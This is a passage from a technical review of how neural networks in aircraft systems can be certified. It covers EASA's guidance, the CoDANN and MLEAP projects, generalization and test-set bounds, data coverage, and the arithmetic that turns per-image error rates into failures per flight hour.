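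Cima and colleagues prefer to measure the error of g directly on the aircraft's hardware and calculate the bound from that error. The bound then applies to the network that will fly, however it was changed before deployment. The applicant still compares f with g, but mainly to keep a traceable link between them and to detect anything unusual. When pruning or quantization requires extra training, Cima and colleagues also recommend doing that step during the original training phase.

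They note that this may be slow, because aircraft hardware is designed to process a live camera feed rather than large data sets. The delay matters mainly for complexity-based bounds, which use the error on the training data. At six images per second, processing ten million training images would take 19 days, while processing 15,000 images for a test-set bound would take 42 minutes.

Quantization also makes it easy to invalidate the test. In one common method, the developer runs a representative set of images through the network to find the range of values at each stage, then uses those ranges to set the coarser scale. If these images come from the test set, the deployed network depends on the test data and the simple bound no longer applies. The developer should take them from the training or validation set.

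### The distribution discriminator

Every bound in the survey assumes that the data come from the operational distribution. In CoDANN, EASA and Daedalean described two ways to check this. The applicant can list operating parameters, such as altitude and time of day, and compare their distribution in the data with the required one. It can also build a "distribution discriminator", a function that should accept data sets drawn from the operational distribution and reject others. Cima and colleagues consider a discriminator more powerful and less subject to human bias than a list of parameters, but harder to interpret.

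A discriminator has to judge whole data sets because the mix of images can be wrong even when each image is ordinary. If 90% of the test images show runways at dusk but only 10% of landings happen at dusk, examining the images one at a time would not reveal the mismatch.

Images make the task difficult because standard statistical tests for comparing distributions do not work well with so many dimensions. The traffic detector divides each camera frame into color tiles of 512 by 512 pixels, or 786,432 numbers per tile. The usual remedy is to reduce each image to a short list of features and compare the distributions of those features. One tool for this is an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image into a short code and rebuild the image from it. The developer can measure how much the code loses by comparing the rebuilt image with the original.

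A mismatch in the features counts against a data set, because a fair sample of operation would also give a fair sample of operational features. A match does not prove that the data are fair, because reducing them to features can lose relevant information. For example, two sets could have identical distributions of brightness and contrast even though one contains no wet runways. An autoencoder might preserve the information about wetness, but the applicant would then have to know how its codes are distributed in operation, which is not obvious either.

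To verify a discriminator, the applicant has to estimate how often it rejects good data sets and how often it accepts bad ones. Cima and colleagues ask for a careful analysis of the remaining probability that out-of-distribution data will go undetected, because no generalization guarantee covers such data. Estimating these error rates takes a lot of data, because each trial uses a whole data set. To show with 95% confidence that a discriminator accepts fewer than 1% of bad data sets, an applicant would need to test it on about 300 independent bad data sets, and it would have to reject them all. At 15,000 images each, that would be 4.5 million images.

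An applicant could easily make bad data sets by resampling existing images, for example by including too many taken at dusk. These sets would not be independent and would only represent departures that someone had thought of. Choosing the trials would therefore reintroduce the human bias that the discriminator was supposed to avoid.

### Unfamiliar inputs and uncertainty in flight

The same assumption has to hold in operation, where a monitor checks inputs as they arrive. Cima and colleagues suggest combining operating parameters, image measurements such as brightness and contrast, and a learned detector of out-of-distribution inputs. They warn against relying on image correction. Software can brighten a very dark image to a normal average brightness, but this does not restore detail the camera missed.

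The EASA and Daedalean reports treat out-of-distribution detection as an essential part of the system, subject to statistical analysis similar to that of the network it protects. They discuss a 2020 taxiing system whose developers included an autoencoder for this purpose but did not trust it to enforce safety. CoDANN II requires more of a detector but does not establish that one for camera images can meet the requirement.

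Some engineers propose leaving the network at a low assurance level and putting a simpler, trusted monitor around it. ASTM F3269-17, an industry standard for drones, describes this arrangement, but EASA did not recognize it as a means of compliance when the report appeared. Cima and colleagues accept that it can work where a safe fallback exists, such as stopping a taxiing aircraft. It is less promising for detecting traffic, because a monitor would have to find an aircraft itself to detect that the network had missed it. They therefore want a high assurance level for the network, the tracking software and the out-of-distribution monitor together.

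A network can also report how confident it is in each answer. The report's requirement for such figures is calibration:

P( correct | stated confidence = p ) = p

If a network is well calibrated, about 700 of every 1,000 detections with a stated confidence of 70% should be correct. Cima and colleagues note that researchers found neural networks fairly well calibrated in 2005 but not in 2017, after networks had grown and training methods had changed. Developers can often correct poor calibration with a simple rescaling fitted to the validation set, but they still have to check the result experimentally. The corrected confidence is meaningful only for inputs from the expected distribution, because a network may be confident but wrong about a kind of object it has never seen.

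In a milder example of a network relying on the wrong cue, Daedalean's detector identified a traffic cone as a helicopter. The developers had trained it on images of a helicopter model whose rotor sits on a triangular part that resembles a cone.

Calibration is also an average, and errors can cluster. The tracking software combines detections from successive frames and usually assumes that their errors are uncorrelated. That assumption may be reasonable if the network fails because of a quirk in a single image, but if it fails because the training data included few aircraft against snow, it will probably keep failing while snow is in view. Cima and colleagues therefore recommend examining average errors within separate parts of the ODD as well as across the whole.

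### A company's part in writing the guidance

Daedalean had a commercial interest in the outcome. Both reports used the kind of system it was developing, and CoDANN II named Honeywell and Avidyne as its partners in bringing machine-learning avionics to market. In a press release quoted by Vertical, an aviation magazine, van Dijk said that the second project would take a real system "through a certification trajectory" to find the open questions. Daedalean owns the copyright in CoDANN II and later advertised that the two reports had "partly led to" EASA's first guidance on machine learning.

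A company in this position could steer an authority toward evidence that it can already produce. The report's stance on monitors may be an example. Requiring a high assurance level for the network makes approval harder for everyone, but less so for Daedalean, which has spent two years on learning assurance, than for a competitor relying on a simple monitor. The authors also had some reason to be optimistic about their method. CoDANN II describes correct data and learning assurance as providing "a mathematical proof of the correctness of the system". A generalization bound proves much less, since it only limits an average error.

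EASA sought public comment on its draft guidance, but not on the reports themselves. The consultation opened in April 2021 and, according to EASA (2021), closed on 30 June. CoDANN II was published on 21 May, according to Aviation Today (2021), so readers had about 40 days to compare it with the draft guidance before comments were due.

EASA staff also co-wrote both reports, and the agency had the same kind of contract with Collins Aerospace, a large avionics manufacturer, to study mathematical proof methods for learned components. Cima and colleagues mention a 2021 white paper from DEEL, another group working on certification, with findings compatible with the first report. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up for the FAA, applied the W-shaped process to a landing system. It is less reassuring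 because Daedalean carried out that study too, on its own product.

The objection is weak against the statistics, because anyone can check the formulas, and the finding that complexity-based bounds are too loose did not help a company that wanted to certify a large network. It is stronger against the safety analysis. The public version of CoDANN II omits the fault trees, the assignment of assurance levels and the analysis of how the tracking software handles the network's errors, all for confidentiality. People who commented on EASA's guidance therefore could not see how Daedalean proposed to get from a bound on the network's error to a claim about the aircraft's safety.

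## The MLEAP project and later attempts to supply the evidence

The Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) project, which EASA expected to refine its method for LM-04, ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with funding from the EU's Horizon Europe program. Its researchers calculated generalization bounds for networks that detect aircraft damage, transcribe speech and help drones avoid collisions. The bounds were useful only for the collision-avoidance networks, which are small and had a very large amount of training data.

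### The consortium and its use cases

Three organizations carried out the project: Airbus Protect, a risk-management subsidiary of Airbus; LNE, the French national metrology and testing laboratory; and Numalis, an 18-person company that sells a tool for analyzing the robustness of neural networks. Their full results appear in EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), with a disclaimer that the opinions are the contractors' own. An applicant therefore can't treat the recommendations as EASA-accepted means of compliance.

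The *MLEAP* executive summary by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues describes three tasks, which covered the completeness and representativeness of data, generalization, and the robustness and stability of trained models. On robustness, they found that current methods can mostly prove properties only near a given input, except for some models with few inputs.

The consortium worked on three aviation use cases:

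- Speech transcription for air traffic control, with a target of at most 10% of words wrong, whatever the speaker's accent.
- Visual inspection of parked aircraft for dents and lightning damage, with a target accuracy of 95%.
- ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones that looks up its advice in a table of about 600 million entries. A set of 45 small neural networks replaces the table to save memory.

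### Thirteen bounds and a set of clothing images

The consortium selected 13 published bounds and first tried them on Fashion-MNIST, a public dataset of small grayscale images of clothing in ten categories. The dataset has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The consortium designed six networks, ranging from about 570,000 to 22 million weights.

The error measure was cross-entropy, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct category. A network that assigns every category a probability of 10% has a cross-entropy of ln(10), or about 2.3. The consortium wanted a value below 1.

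Before training, the consortium had to assume values for quantities that could only be measured afterward. The resulting upper bounds on the generalization gap ranged from 1.8 to more than 62,000. Using measured values after training reduced many of the bounds, but the lowest was still 1.2, while the measured gap was at most 0.4.

A bound that Vitaly Feldman and Jan Vondrák published in 2018 shows how much depends on the assumptions. It uses the stability of the training algorithm, γ, which is the most that replacing one training example can change the loss on any input. With N training examples, the limit on the gap is:

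8 × √( (2γ + 1/N) × ln(8/δ) )

The consortium assumed that γ was 0.2. With 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the limit is then about 11.4 for every network, however it is built. To lower the limit to 1, the developer would have to show that γ was below about 0.0015.

The bounds were also an unreliable guide to design. Before training, most of them favored networks with fewer weights, so the consortium's first choice was the smallest fully connected network, with five layers. When it tuned the fully connected networks on validation data, an 11-layer network with six times as many weights performed best.

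The consortium then designed a smaller image network, with about 425,000 weights, to improve the bounds. One PAC-Bayes limit fell from 14.4 to 0.8, while test accuracy fell from 91% to 89%. Adding the training loss of about 0.2 gives an operational loss of at most 1, and a loss of 1 corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the correct category. This is a weak guarantee for a network that is right 89% of the time. Another limit fell to 0.54, but its proof requires a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, and the loss of a deep network is not convex.

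### The aviation networks

The consortium applied four of the bounds to all three aviation use cases. The table gives the lowest and highest limits for each.

| Use case | Weights | Training data | Limits before training | Limits after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dent detection | 7 million | About 3,700 images | 2,250 to 1.6 million | 15 to 4,642 |
| Speech transcription | 310 million | About 5,500 recordings for fine-tuning | 810 to 3 billion | 7 to 16,425 |
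| Collision avoidance | 13,000 per network | About 13 million table entries per network | 0.02 to 1.2 | 0.008 to 0.1 |

The dent detector has about 1,900 weights per training image, while each collision-avoidance network has about 1,000 training examples per weight. This difference accounts for most of the contrast in the table.

Even the collision-avoidance result needs some caution. The consortium retrained one of these networks and calculated nine bounds for it, and five were still above 1.5. The training examples also lie on a regular grid, so they are not a random sample of the encounters a drone will have in flight, and the bounds give little information about the average error over those encounters.

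A small average error does not guarantee the right advice either. Each network estimates a cost for each of five possible commands, and the system picks the command with the lowest cost. If the two lowest costs differ by 1%, errors of just over half a percent in opposite directions can change the command. The consortium itself noted that its bounds had no direct link to the accuracy of the commands.

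### The bound that the consortium passed over

EASA's fallback for large networks is a test-set bound. The MLEAP consortium considered one, but calculated that a margin of 0.0001 at 99% confidence would require about 265 million test points, and turned to the bounds in the literature instead. This was a poor reason to set the test-set bound aside, because few vision systems need such a narrow margin and a complexity-based bound would need far more data to achieve it.

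The consortium missed a bound on accuracy that it could have calculated from the clothing images. With 10,000 independent test images, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 1.2 percentage points at 95% confidence, so the small network with 89% test accuracy would be right at least 87.8% of the time on new images from the same source. Even if the consortium had used the test images to choose among all seven networks, the margin would grow only to 1.6 points.

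The consortium had 522 test images for dents. If the images are independent and representative, and the developer counts each one as a success or a failure, they limit the difference between test error and operational error to 5.4 percentage points. That limit is too wide for many safety arguments, but it is meaningful, unlike a limit of 15 on the average loss.

The lightning-strike detector had only three test images, too few for any method to show that it would generalize. One version was evaluated on six validation images containing 13 areas of damage and found only five of them. The consortium nevertheless counted it as meeting the accuracy target because its precision was 98.9%, meaning that almost everything it marked was real damage.

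### What the consortium recommended

Galibert and colleagues concluded that generalization bounds can be precise for moderately sized networks but are inconclusive for deep ones. They still recommended calculating the bounds before and after training, but combining them with other evidence, such as statistical comparisons between models, simulation of different operating conditions, prediction intervals, and a detailed analysis of the remaining errors. They call this combination "generalisation assurance".

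This is sensible engineering advice, but it is not a finished means of compliance. It sets no minimum test-set size or confidence level, so an applicant cannot tell when the evidence is sufficient.

The dent detector shows in practice how a useless bound can satisfy LM-04 and LM-14, EASA's requests for a bound and for a check of it. The detector's generalization gap is certainly below 4,642, and the test data are consistent with this. The consortium acknowledged that such bounds pass the check but give no confidence in the network's performance.

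### Counting what the data contain

The consortium reviewed more than 80 references on data quality and identified more than 15 factors that affect completeness and representativeness. It found no ready-made method for assessing either property. Developers have to assess them case by case, usually with extensive expert work, because they rarely know the true distribution of operating conditions. The consortium suggested that applicants start by documenting which factors they considered, which methods they chose and why.

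One of the more useful methods, Maximum Uncovered Patterns, divides the data into cells and looks for combinations with too few examples. Imagine 1,000 runway images, sorted by light and runway surface:

| | Dry | Wet | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 700 | 180 | 25 |
| Dusk | 75 | 20 | 0 |

If the developer requires at least 30 images, snow fails because it has only 25 in total. The method reports "snow" once instead of listing its two cells separately. Dusk has 95 images and wet runways have 200, so each passes alone, but their combination fails with only 20. The developer then knows to collect more images of snow, and of wet runways at dusk.

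Entropy summarizes the same table in one number. If pᵢ is the share of images in cell i, then:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The result is 1.33 bits, compared with a maximum of 2.58 bits for six equally full cells, so the images are about as varied as if they were spread evenly over two and a half cells. Entropy is useful for comparing two versions of a data set, but it doesn't show which conditions are missing, and swapping the counts for dry and snowy runways would leave it unchanged. A high value is not always desirable. If 70% of landings take place by day on dry runways, a representative data set should be just as uneven.

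The consortium encountered this conflict in its air traffic control recordings. Women made up 25% of the recordings, compared with about 5% of pilots, controllers and maintenance technicians worldwide, so the data was not representative. It was not complete either, because cell counting showed too few women with Italian, Portuguese and Chinese accents. Someone who knows the system's intended use has to decide whether representativeness or completeness matters more, and choose the attributes and the minimum count. The consortium also had to guess what the labels for the speakers' roles meant.

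The number of cells also grows quickly as parameters are added. Ten operating parameters with five ranges each give almost 9.8 million cells, and 30 images in each would require 293 million images. Developers can count cells for only a few parameters at a time, so they have to know in advance which combinations are likely to cause trouble.

Better apparent coverage may not produce a better model. The consortium expanded its 37 lightning-strike images with rotated, blurred and otherwise altered copies. A plot of the main patterns in the pixels then showed much fuller coverage, which the consortium took as a sign of improved completeness. But when it trained a detector on the expanded set, precision fell from 70% to 54%. The evaluation used only six images, so the drop could be due to chance, but the result gives no evidence that the fuller coverage helped.

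### Predicting fatigue life

Ladrón, Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues (2025), from the Technical University of Madrid and Airbus Defence and Space, took a more conventional statistical approach in *A Certifiable Machine Learning-Based Pipeline to Predict Fatigue Life of Aircraft Structures*. They wanted to predict how many flights a part of a wing can make before a detectable crack appears. Engineers normally calculate this by running aerodynamic and structural simulations for each segment of a mission, which is slow and expensive.

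The pipeline first estimates stresses from flight parameters such as altitude, airspeed and fuel weight, using quadratic formulas on the ground and a small neural network in flight. Two more small networks, with nine and seven inputs, convert the stresses into fatigue damage. Miner's rule, an established engineering formula, then adds up the damage to give the fatigue life.

The data covered 38 places on the wing of a tactical aircraft, seven missions and four levels of stress concentration, for a total of 1,064 combinations. For each place, Ladrón and colleagues used five missions for training, one for validation and one for testing. In the test set, the median error in fatigue life was 3.6%, but the mean was 11.4% and the worst was 425%. The large errors mostly affected parts that would last more than a million flights, where a mistake matters little. For lives between 1,000 and a million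 flights, the mean error was 4.0% and the worst was 17.7%.

They also calculated a prediction interval from the validation cases, about 95% of which had errors below 13.5%. Of the test cases, 95.2% had errors below that threshold, with a confidence interval from 88.3% to 98.7%, which matches 80 successes in 84 cases. If the pipeline predicts 100,000 flights, the true life should therefore lie between 86,500 and 113,500 flights in about 95% of cases, although the test results are also consistent with a rate as low as 88%.

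The evidence consists of errors on held-out data, a calibrated interval, and statistical tests of whether the training and test data have similar distributions. None of it relies on a complexity-based bound. It is much more informative than MLEAP's bounds for dent detection, because an engineer can compare a 13.5% error with the safety factors already used for fatigue.

However, the confidence interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the 84 cases as independent when many share a mission or a part of the wing. Each mission also appears in the training data for other parts of the wing, so the test measures how well the pipeline fills in missing combinations of known missions and locations. It provides much less evidence about how the pipeline would perform on an eighth mission, which a new operator would bring.

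The "true" fatigue lives also came from the conventional calculation, so the study shows that the networks reproduce that calculation and would carry over any errors in it. Ladrón and colleagues present the pipeline as a complement to the traditional method, which is a reasonable use.

### Why small models are easier to justify

A test-set bound does not depend on the size of the model, so a fatigue model and a runway detector with the same test results support the same statistical claim. The fatigue model is easier to justify because engineers can examine the assumptions behind the claim.

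When a model has fewer than ten inputs, engineers can plot each one and see where the data are sparse. Ladrón and colleagues noticed that stress predictions were slightly worse for one mission and traced this to altitudes and masses that were rare in the other missions. A camera image has far too many inputs for this, and plotting any one pixel would not show whether the data include enough aircraft seen through haze.

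The developer of a fatigue model can also fill a gap in the data by running the conventional calculation again for the missing conditions. Filling a gap in camera data usually requires more flights and labeling, or synthetic images whose realism must be justified separately.

However, a small model still needs independent data. The fatigue study had more than a thousand combinations from only seven missions, and using a smaller network would not have made the data more varied.

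## From failures per flight hour to errors per image

A test on held-out images gives an upper limit on the share of images that a network gets wrong. The aircraft's safety assessment limits failures per flight hour. To convert one into the other, an engineer has to know how many images the network processes in an hour, how many errors it takes to cause a failure, and whether errors tend to occur in clusters.

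### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a component has a probability p of failing in any one hour, independently of the other hours. It then gets through n hours without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. If a test of n hours ends with no failures, the engineer can reject any value of p that would have made such a clean result less likely than δ. Setting e^(−np) equal to δ gives the length of test needed:

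n = ln(1/δ) / p

At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the test has to last about 3 divided by the target rate. The last column of the table assumes a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

| Target rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 days |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 1 year |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 100 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 10,000 years |

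If one failure occurs during the test, demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour takes about 474,000 hours instead of 300,000. If the developer then corrects the fault, the software has changed, and strictly speaking the count of hours restarts.

The rule works equally well for images, landings or miles, and car makers run into the same arithmetic with mileage targets.

### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

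Two papers from 1993 are the standard references on this problem. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center considered three ways to establish a very low failure rate. Direct testing takes far too long, as the table shows. Reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the times between failures as developers remove faults, also need too much testing. The third is to run several separately written programs and compare their answers, which works only if the programs rarely fail together.

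There was already evidence against that assumption. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson took 27 programs that students had written separately from one specification and ran them on a million inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli pointed out that nobody could establish independence by experiment at the failure rates required, because measuring how often two programs fail together takes as long as testing the pair directly.

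Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University in London reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They used Bayesian statistics, in which an engineer starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it with test results. An engineer who starts with almost no information and sees t hours without a failure should expect only about a 50% chance of getting through the next t hours without one. A year without a failure therefore gives only about even odds of another, which is far from demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour.

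Prior evidence can help, but it has to supply most of the confidence. Suppose engineers are 90% sure before testing that a component fails at most once in a billion hours, and think that its rate is otherwise about 10⁻⁴ per hour. At the higher rate, a 30,000-hour test would have only a 5% chance of finishing without a failure, so a clean test should raise their confidence to over 99%. But if the alternative is 10⁻⁷ per hour, a clean test is almost certain either way, so it can't distinguish the two rates and their confidence stays at about 90%.

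For conventional software, the initial confidence comes from disciplined development, mathematical proof and experience with similar products. Neural networks have a shorter record, so applicants have less basis for such confidence, but the networks' errors are often frequent enough to measure.

### Thirty images a second

A neural network with fixed weights always gives the same answer for the same image, so the randomness in its failures comes from which images it receives. Its failure probability is the probability of receiving an image in operation that it gets wrong, which is the expected error R that generalization bounds limit.

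Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, proposed using a generalization bound in the safety analysis to derive a limit on the rate of a hazard. They acknowledged that this would be more ambitious than current practice for ordinary software. If the bound was too high, the developer would add training data, including unusual cases, and try again. They warned that hand-picking cases could make the data differ from what the system encounters in operation, which would undermine the bound.

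A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour. If any single error counts as a failure and the target is 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, the network may be wrong on at most

10⁻⁵ / 108,000 ≈ 9 × 10⁻¹¹

of its images, or about one in 11 billion. By the zero-failure rule, the developer would need 32 billion independent images without an error. No vision network is anywhere near this accurate. At an error rate of 1%, it would make about 1,080 errors an hour.

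Systems therefore seldom act on one image. If it takes five consecutive errors to cause a failure, and errors are independent, a 1% error rate gives

108,000 × 0.01⁵ ≈ 10⁻⁵ failures per hour

A rule that simple software can implement has relaxed the requirement on the network by a factor of about 100 million.

*Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), a thesis written with Leonardo Helicopters, gives formulas for three kinds of failure: a single large error, k large errors in a row, and at least m large errors within a time window. The formula for k in a row is (N/k) × pᵏ for N outputs an hour. For the camera it gives about 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is too low by a factor of five because the formula counts only separate blocks of k outputs, whereas a run of errors can begin at any image.

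The power of five also magnifies uncertainty about the error rate. Suppose the developer measured 1% on 15,000 independent images, so that Hoeffding's inequality allows a true rate of up to 2%. Using 2% gives 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ failures per hour, 32 times the result for 1%. Dalla Corte adds an allowance for the generalization gap after converting to an hourly rate. The procedure EASA suggests in its 2024 concept paper is safer because the applicant adds the margin to the model's error before working out the effect of later processing.

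### When errors persist

The five-in-a-row calculation depends almost entirely on the assumption that errors in successive images are independent, but whatever confused the network in one image is probably still there a thirtieth of a second later.

In a simple model, the overall error rate stays at 1%, but each error is followed by an error on the next image with probability r. A new run of errors then starts on average 108,000 × 0.01 × (1 − r) times an hour, and a run reaches five images with probability r⁴.

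| Chance that the next image is also wrong | Average length of a run | Runs of five or more per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 1 image | 0.00001 |
| 10% | 1.1 images | 0.1 |
| 50% | 2 images | 34 |
| 90% | 10 images | 71 |
| 99% | 100 images | 10 |

All five networks would get the same score on a test that counted wrong images. Even a 10% chance that an error repeats makes failures about 9,000 times more frequent than they would be if errors were independent. At 99%, there are fewer runs of errors because each one is longer, but a typical run would leave the aircraft with wrong information for over three seconds.

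Dalla Corte recognizes the difficulty and keeps the hourly formulas out of the thesis's main method because they rest on strong assumptions. For its example, a system that aligns a helicopter with a runway, the thesis lists correlated errors over time among the uncertainties and proposes a correlation analysis to deal with them. The developer needs continuous recordings for that analysis, because a test set of isolated images, however large, contains no information about r.

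### Pai's emergency braking example

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) gives the most complete public derivation of a model requirement from a safety objective. Its example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. A camera sends images to a neural network, simple software looks for repeated detections, and a controller raises the alert. The system can also apply the brakes, but the analysis excludes that function.

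Pilots are supposed to notice the signs themselves, so the alert is an additional layer of protection. An earlier study by Dmitriev and colleagues, on which Pai builds, therefore classed a malfunction of the alert as Minor, with an allowance of 10⁻³ per flight hour. A fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine to cause a system failure, divides this allowance among the components. Under this division, the machine learning constituent may miss signs with a probability of at most 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight.

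An average flight lasts four hours and passes two signs, so the target becomes 2 × 10⁻⁴. Pai labels this figure "per flight" or "per taxi operation", but dividing by two signs makes sense only if the result is per sign. A rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign equals 10⁻⁴ missed signs per flight hour, a tenth of the total allowance.

The system has 12 images in which to detect a sign. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, the pilot takes three seconds to react, and the network must detect signs from at most 85 meters away. At full speed the aircraft covers 46 meters during the pilot's reaction and another 20 while braking, which leaves about 19 meters, or 1.2 seconds, for the 12 images.

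Pai reduces the behavior of the constituent to a count. Each image is a hit or a miss, and the software confirms a sign if at least six of the 12 images are hits, in any order. It therefore fails if there are seven or more misses. If each image is missed independently with probability p, the probability of failure is

P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i images are misses. The result reaches the target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 12.4%. Pai rounds this down to a requirement of 10%, at which the formula gives a failure probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵.

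| Quantity | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Probability of failing to confirm a sign | Below 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Detections needed for confirmation | 6 of 12 |
| Expected miss rate in operation | At most 12.4% |
| Miss rate measured in testing | At most 10% |
| Share of misses among 12 images | At most 18.7% |

The last requirement is the average number of misses plus one standard deviation, divided by 12. It can't be a strict limit for every sign, because a network with a 10% miss rate would exceed it at about one sign in nine.

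The maximum allowed miss rate also depends on the confirmation threshold. It is 17.7% of images with a threshold of five and 8.7% with a threshold of seven. Dmitriev and colleagues had chosen five and allowed a miss rate of 19%, which gives a failure probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴ under Pai's formula, twice the target. A lower threshold also makes it easier for a few false detections to trigger an unnecessary alert. The analysis covers only cases where a sign is present, and Pai acknowledges that leaving out false positives makes the requirements too optimistic.

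To set the size of the test, Pai takes half of the difference between 12.4% and 10% as the margin and allows a 0.1% risk of a misleading sample. The two-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality then gives

n = ln(2/0.001) / (2 × 0.012²) ≈ 26,393 independent images

This number is manageable but larger than necessary. With a normal approximation that uses the expected miss rate of about 10%, about 6,800 images would be enough.

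### What the example leaves to be verified

Pai acknowledges that the 12 images are not independent, since they come from one video of the same scene. The paper argues that independence is assumed only to define the requirements, which the developer must verify with realistic, correlated data. It also argues that random errors lie between perfect performance and constant failure, so requirements derived from them meet the safety objective "by construction".

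That last step doesn't hold for the per-image requirement. If glare makes one sign in a hundred impossible to detect, and the network misses 9.1% of the images of all other signs, its overall miss rate is 10%, as required. But it fails to confirm at least 1% of signs, which is 50 times the target.

The 10% figure is therefore useful as a design target and early check, but it is not enough to show that the alert is safe. The developer also has to test the first requirement in the table directly, by counting signs instead of images. By the zero-failure rule, showing a failure probability below 2 × 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence takes about 15,000 independent signs without a missed confirmation, or 7,500 flights at two signs each. This is a large test, but a possible one. Counting signs also avoids any assumption about how errors are related within the 12 images, because each sign produces only one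 result.

The direct test is practical because the failure is classified as Minor. If a missed sign were Hazardous and the target 10,000 times lower, the test would require 150 million signs, so the developer would have to rely instead on an argument about how errors combine.

Pai also assumes that the camera works, that data reach the network uncorrupted, and that no other object resembles the sign. Conventional engineering can support the first two assumptions, but the developer would have to check the third at airports.

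### Feeding a tracking filter

A landing system needs a position, and a count of hits and misses does not provide one. Engineers usually pass a series of position measurements to a tracking filter, which combines each new measurement with a prediction from the aircraft's previous position and speed. EASA (2020), in slides for a symposium on vertical take-off aircraft, summarized the first CoDANN report as finding that traditional safety assessment methods are compatible with neural networks, "with some adaptations".

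Cima and colleagues handle the filter by treating the network as a noisy sensor. They limit the network to single images and leave everything that depends on time to conventional software, which engineers know how to analyze. Without such software, errors accumulate even when the rate per image is small. At 1% per image, the chance of getting every image right for ten seconds is only 5%.

The most common choice is the Kalman filter, which weights each measurement according to how much noise the engineer expects in it. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) introduces a network that estimates its own uncertainty so that a filter can use it. The paper states the Kalman filter's usual assumption as Gaussian white noise of known variance, meaning bell-shaped errors with no pattern over time. Cima and colleagues note that the Kalman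 filter is still the best linear estimator when the errors are not bell-shaped, but the errors must average zero, have a known spread and be uncorrelated from one image to the next.

A generalization bound guarantees none of these properties. It limits the average size of the error, which can be small even if the network always places the runway two meters too far left. Filtering cannot remove this constant bias. Cima and colleagues recommend either correcting the training data or finding the conditions in which the bias occurs and handling them separately. They then recommend testing statistically whether the remaining errors average zero.

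Correlation makes the filter overconfident. If each measurement has a typical error of σ and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of k measurements has a typical error of

σ × √( 1/k + (1 − 1/k) × ρ )

If the typical error is three meters, averaging one second of images (k = 30) reduces it to 0.55 meters when the errors are uncorrelated, but only to 2.2 meters when their correlation is 0.5. A filter designed for uncorrelated errors would report 0.55 meters in both cases, so the pilot or autopilot would rely on a position with four times the reported error. A real Kalman filter gives more weight to recent measurements but has the same problem.

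### Ways to relax the target

When the required error rate is too low for any available network, EASA allows the applicant to look for a tighter bound or to change the system around the network. Designers can change the system in several ways, each of which needs its own evidence.

A landing system runs for only part of a flight. If a two-hour flight includes one approach lasting a minute, a target of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour becomes 2 × 10⁻⁵ per approach. If the system processes 1,800 images during the approach, this allows about one error in 90 million images, which is 120 times less strict than the figure for continuous operation. The applicant needs flight records to show how often and for how long pilots use the function, and the calculation no longer holds if an operator starts flying shorter routes. A direct test needs only 2,500 hours of recording, but it still needs 150,000 failure-free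 approaches, which means as many flights as before.

**Redundancy.** Two networks that fail independently could each fail once in about 300 hours and still meet a joint target of 10⁻⁵ per hour. Dalla Corte similarly calculates that three independent networks, each with a 1% error rate, would produce a wrong majority vote on only 0.03% of inputs, but warns that this is optimistic if their errors are highly correlated. Networks trained on the same images are likely to share the same gaps. EASA asks applicants to check that supposedly independent items have uncorrelated errors, and the obvious way is to run both on the same data and count shared failures. For the pair with the joint target of 10⁻⁵, this check would again take 300,000 hours, as Butler and Finelli would have predicted. A second sensor that works on a different physical principle, such as a radio receiver, gives a better reason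 to expect independence than a second network does.

**Monitors.** A monitor that detects an error can turn a misleading output into a missing one. In the hazard assessment by Cima and colleagues for a traffic detector, wrong guidance with another aircraft on a collision course is Hazardous if the crew receives no warning, but only Minor if the system flags the guidance as wrong. On the scale for large airplanes, the allowable rates for these two categories differ by a factor of 10,000. To claim the whole factor, the applicant would have to show that the monitor misses at most one error in 10,000, which requires testing it on about 30,000 independent errors and detecting them all. A network that fails once in 1,000 hours would take 30 million hours to produce that many. Developers can create errors much faster in simulation, but then they have to show that these resemble the errors that occur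 in flight. They also need to count false alarms, because a monitor that keeps switching the system off makes it useless.

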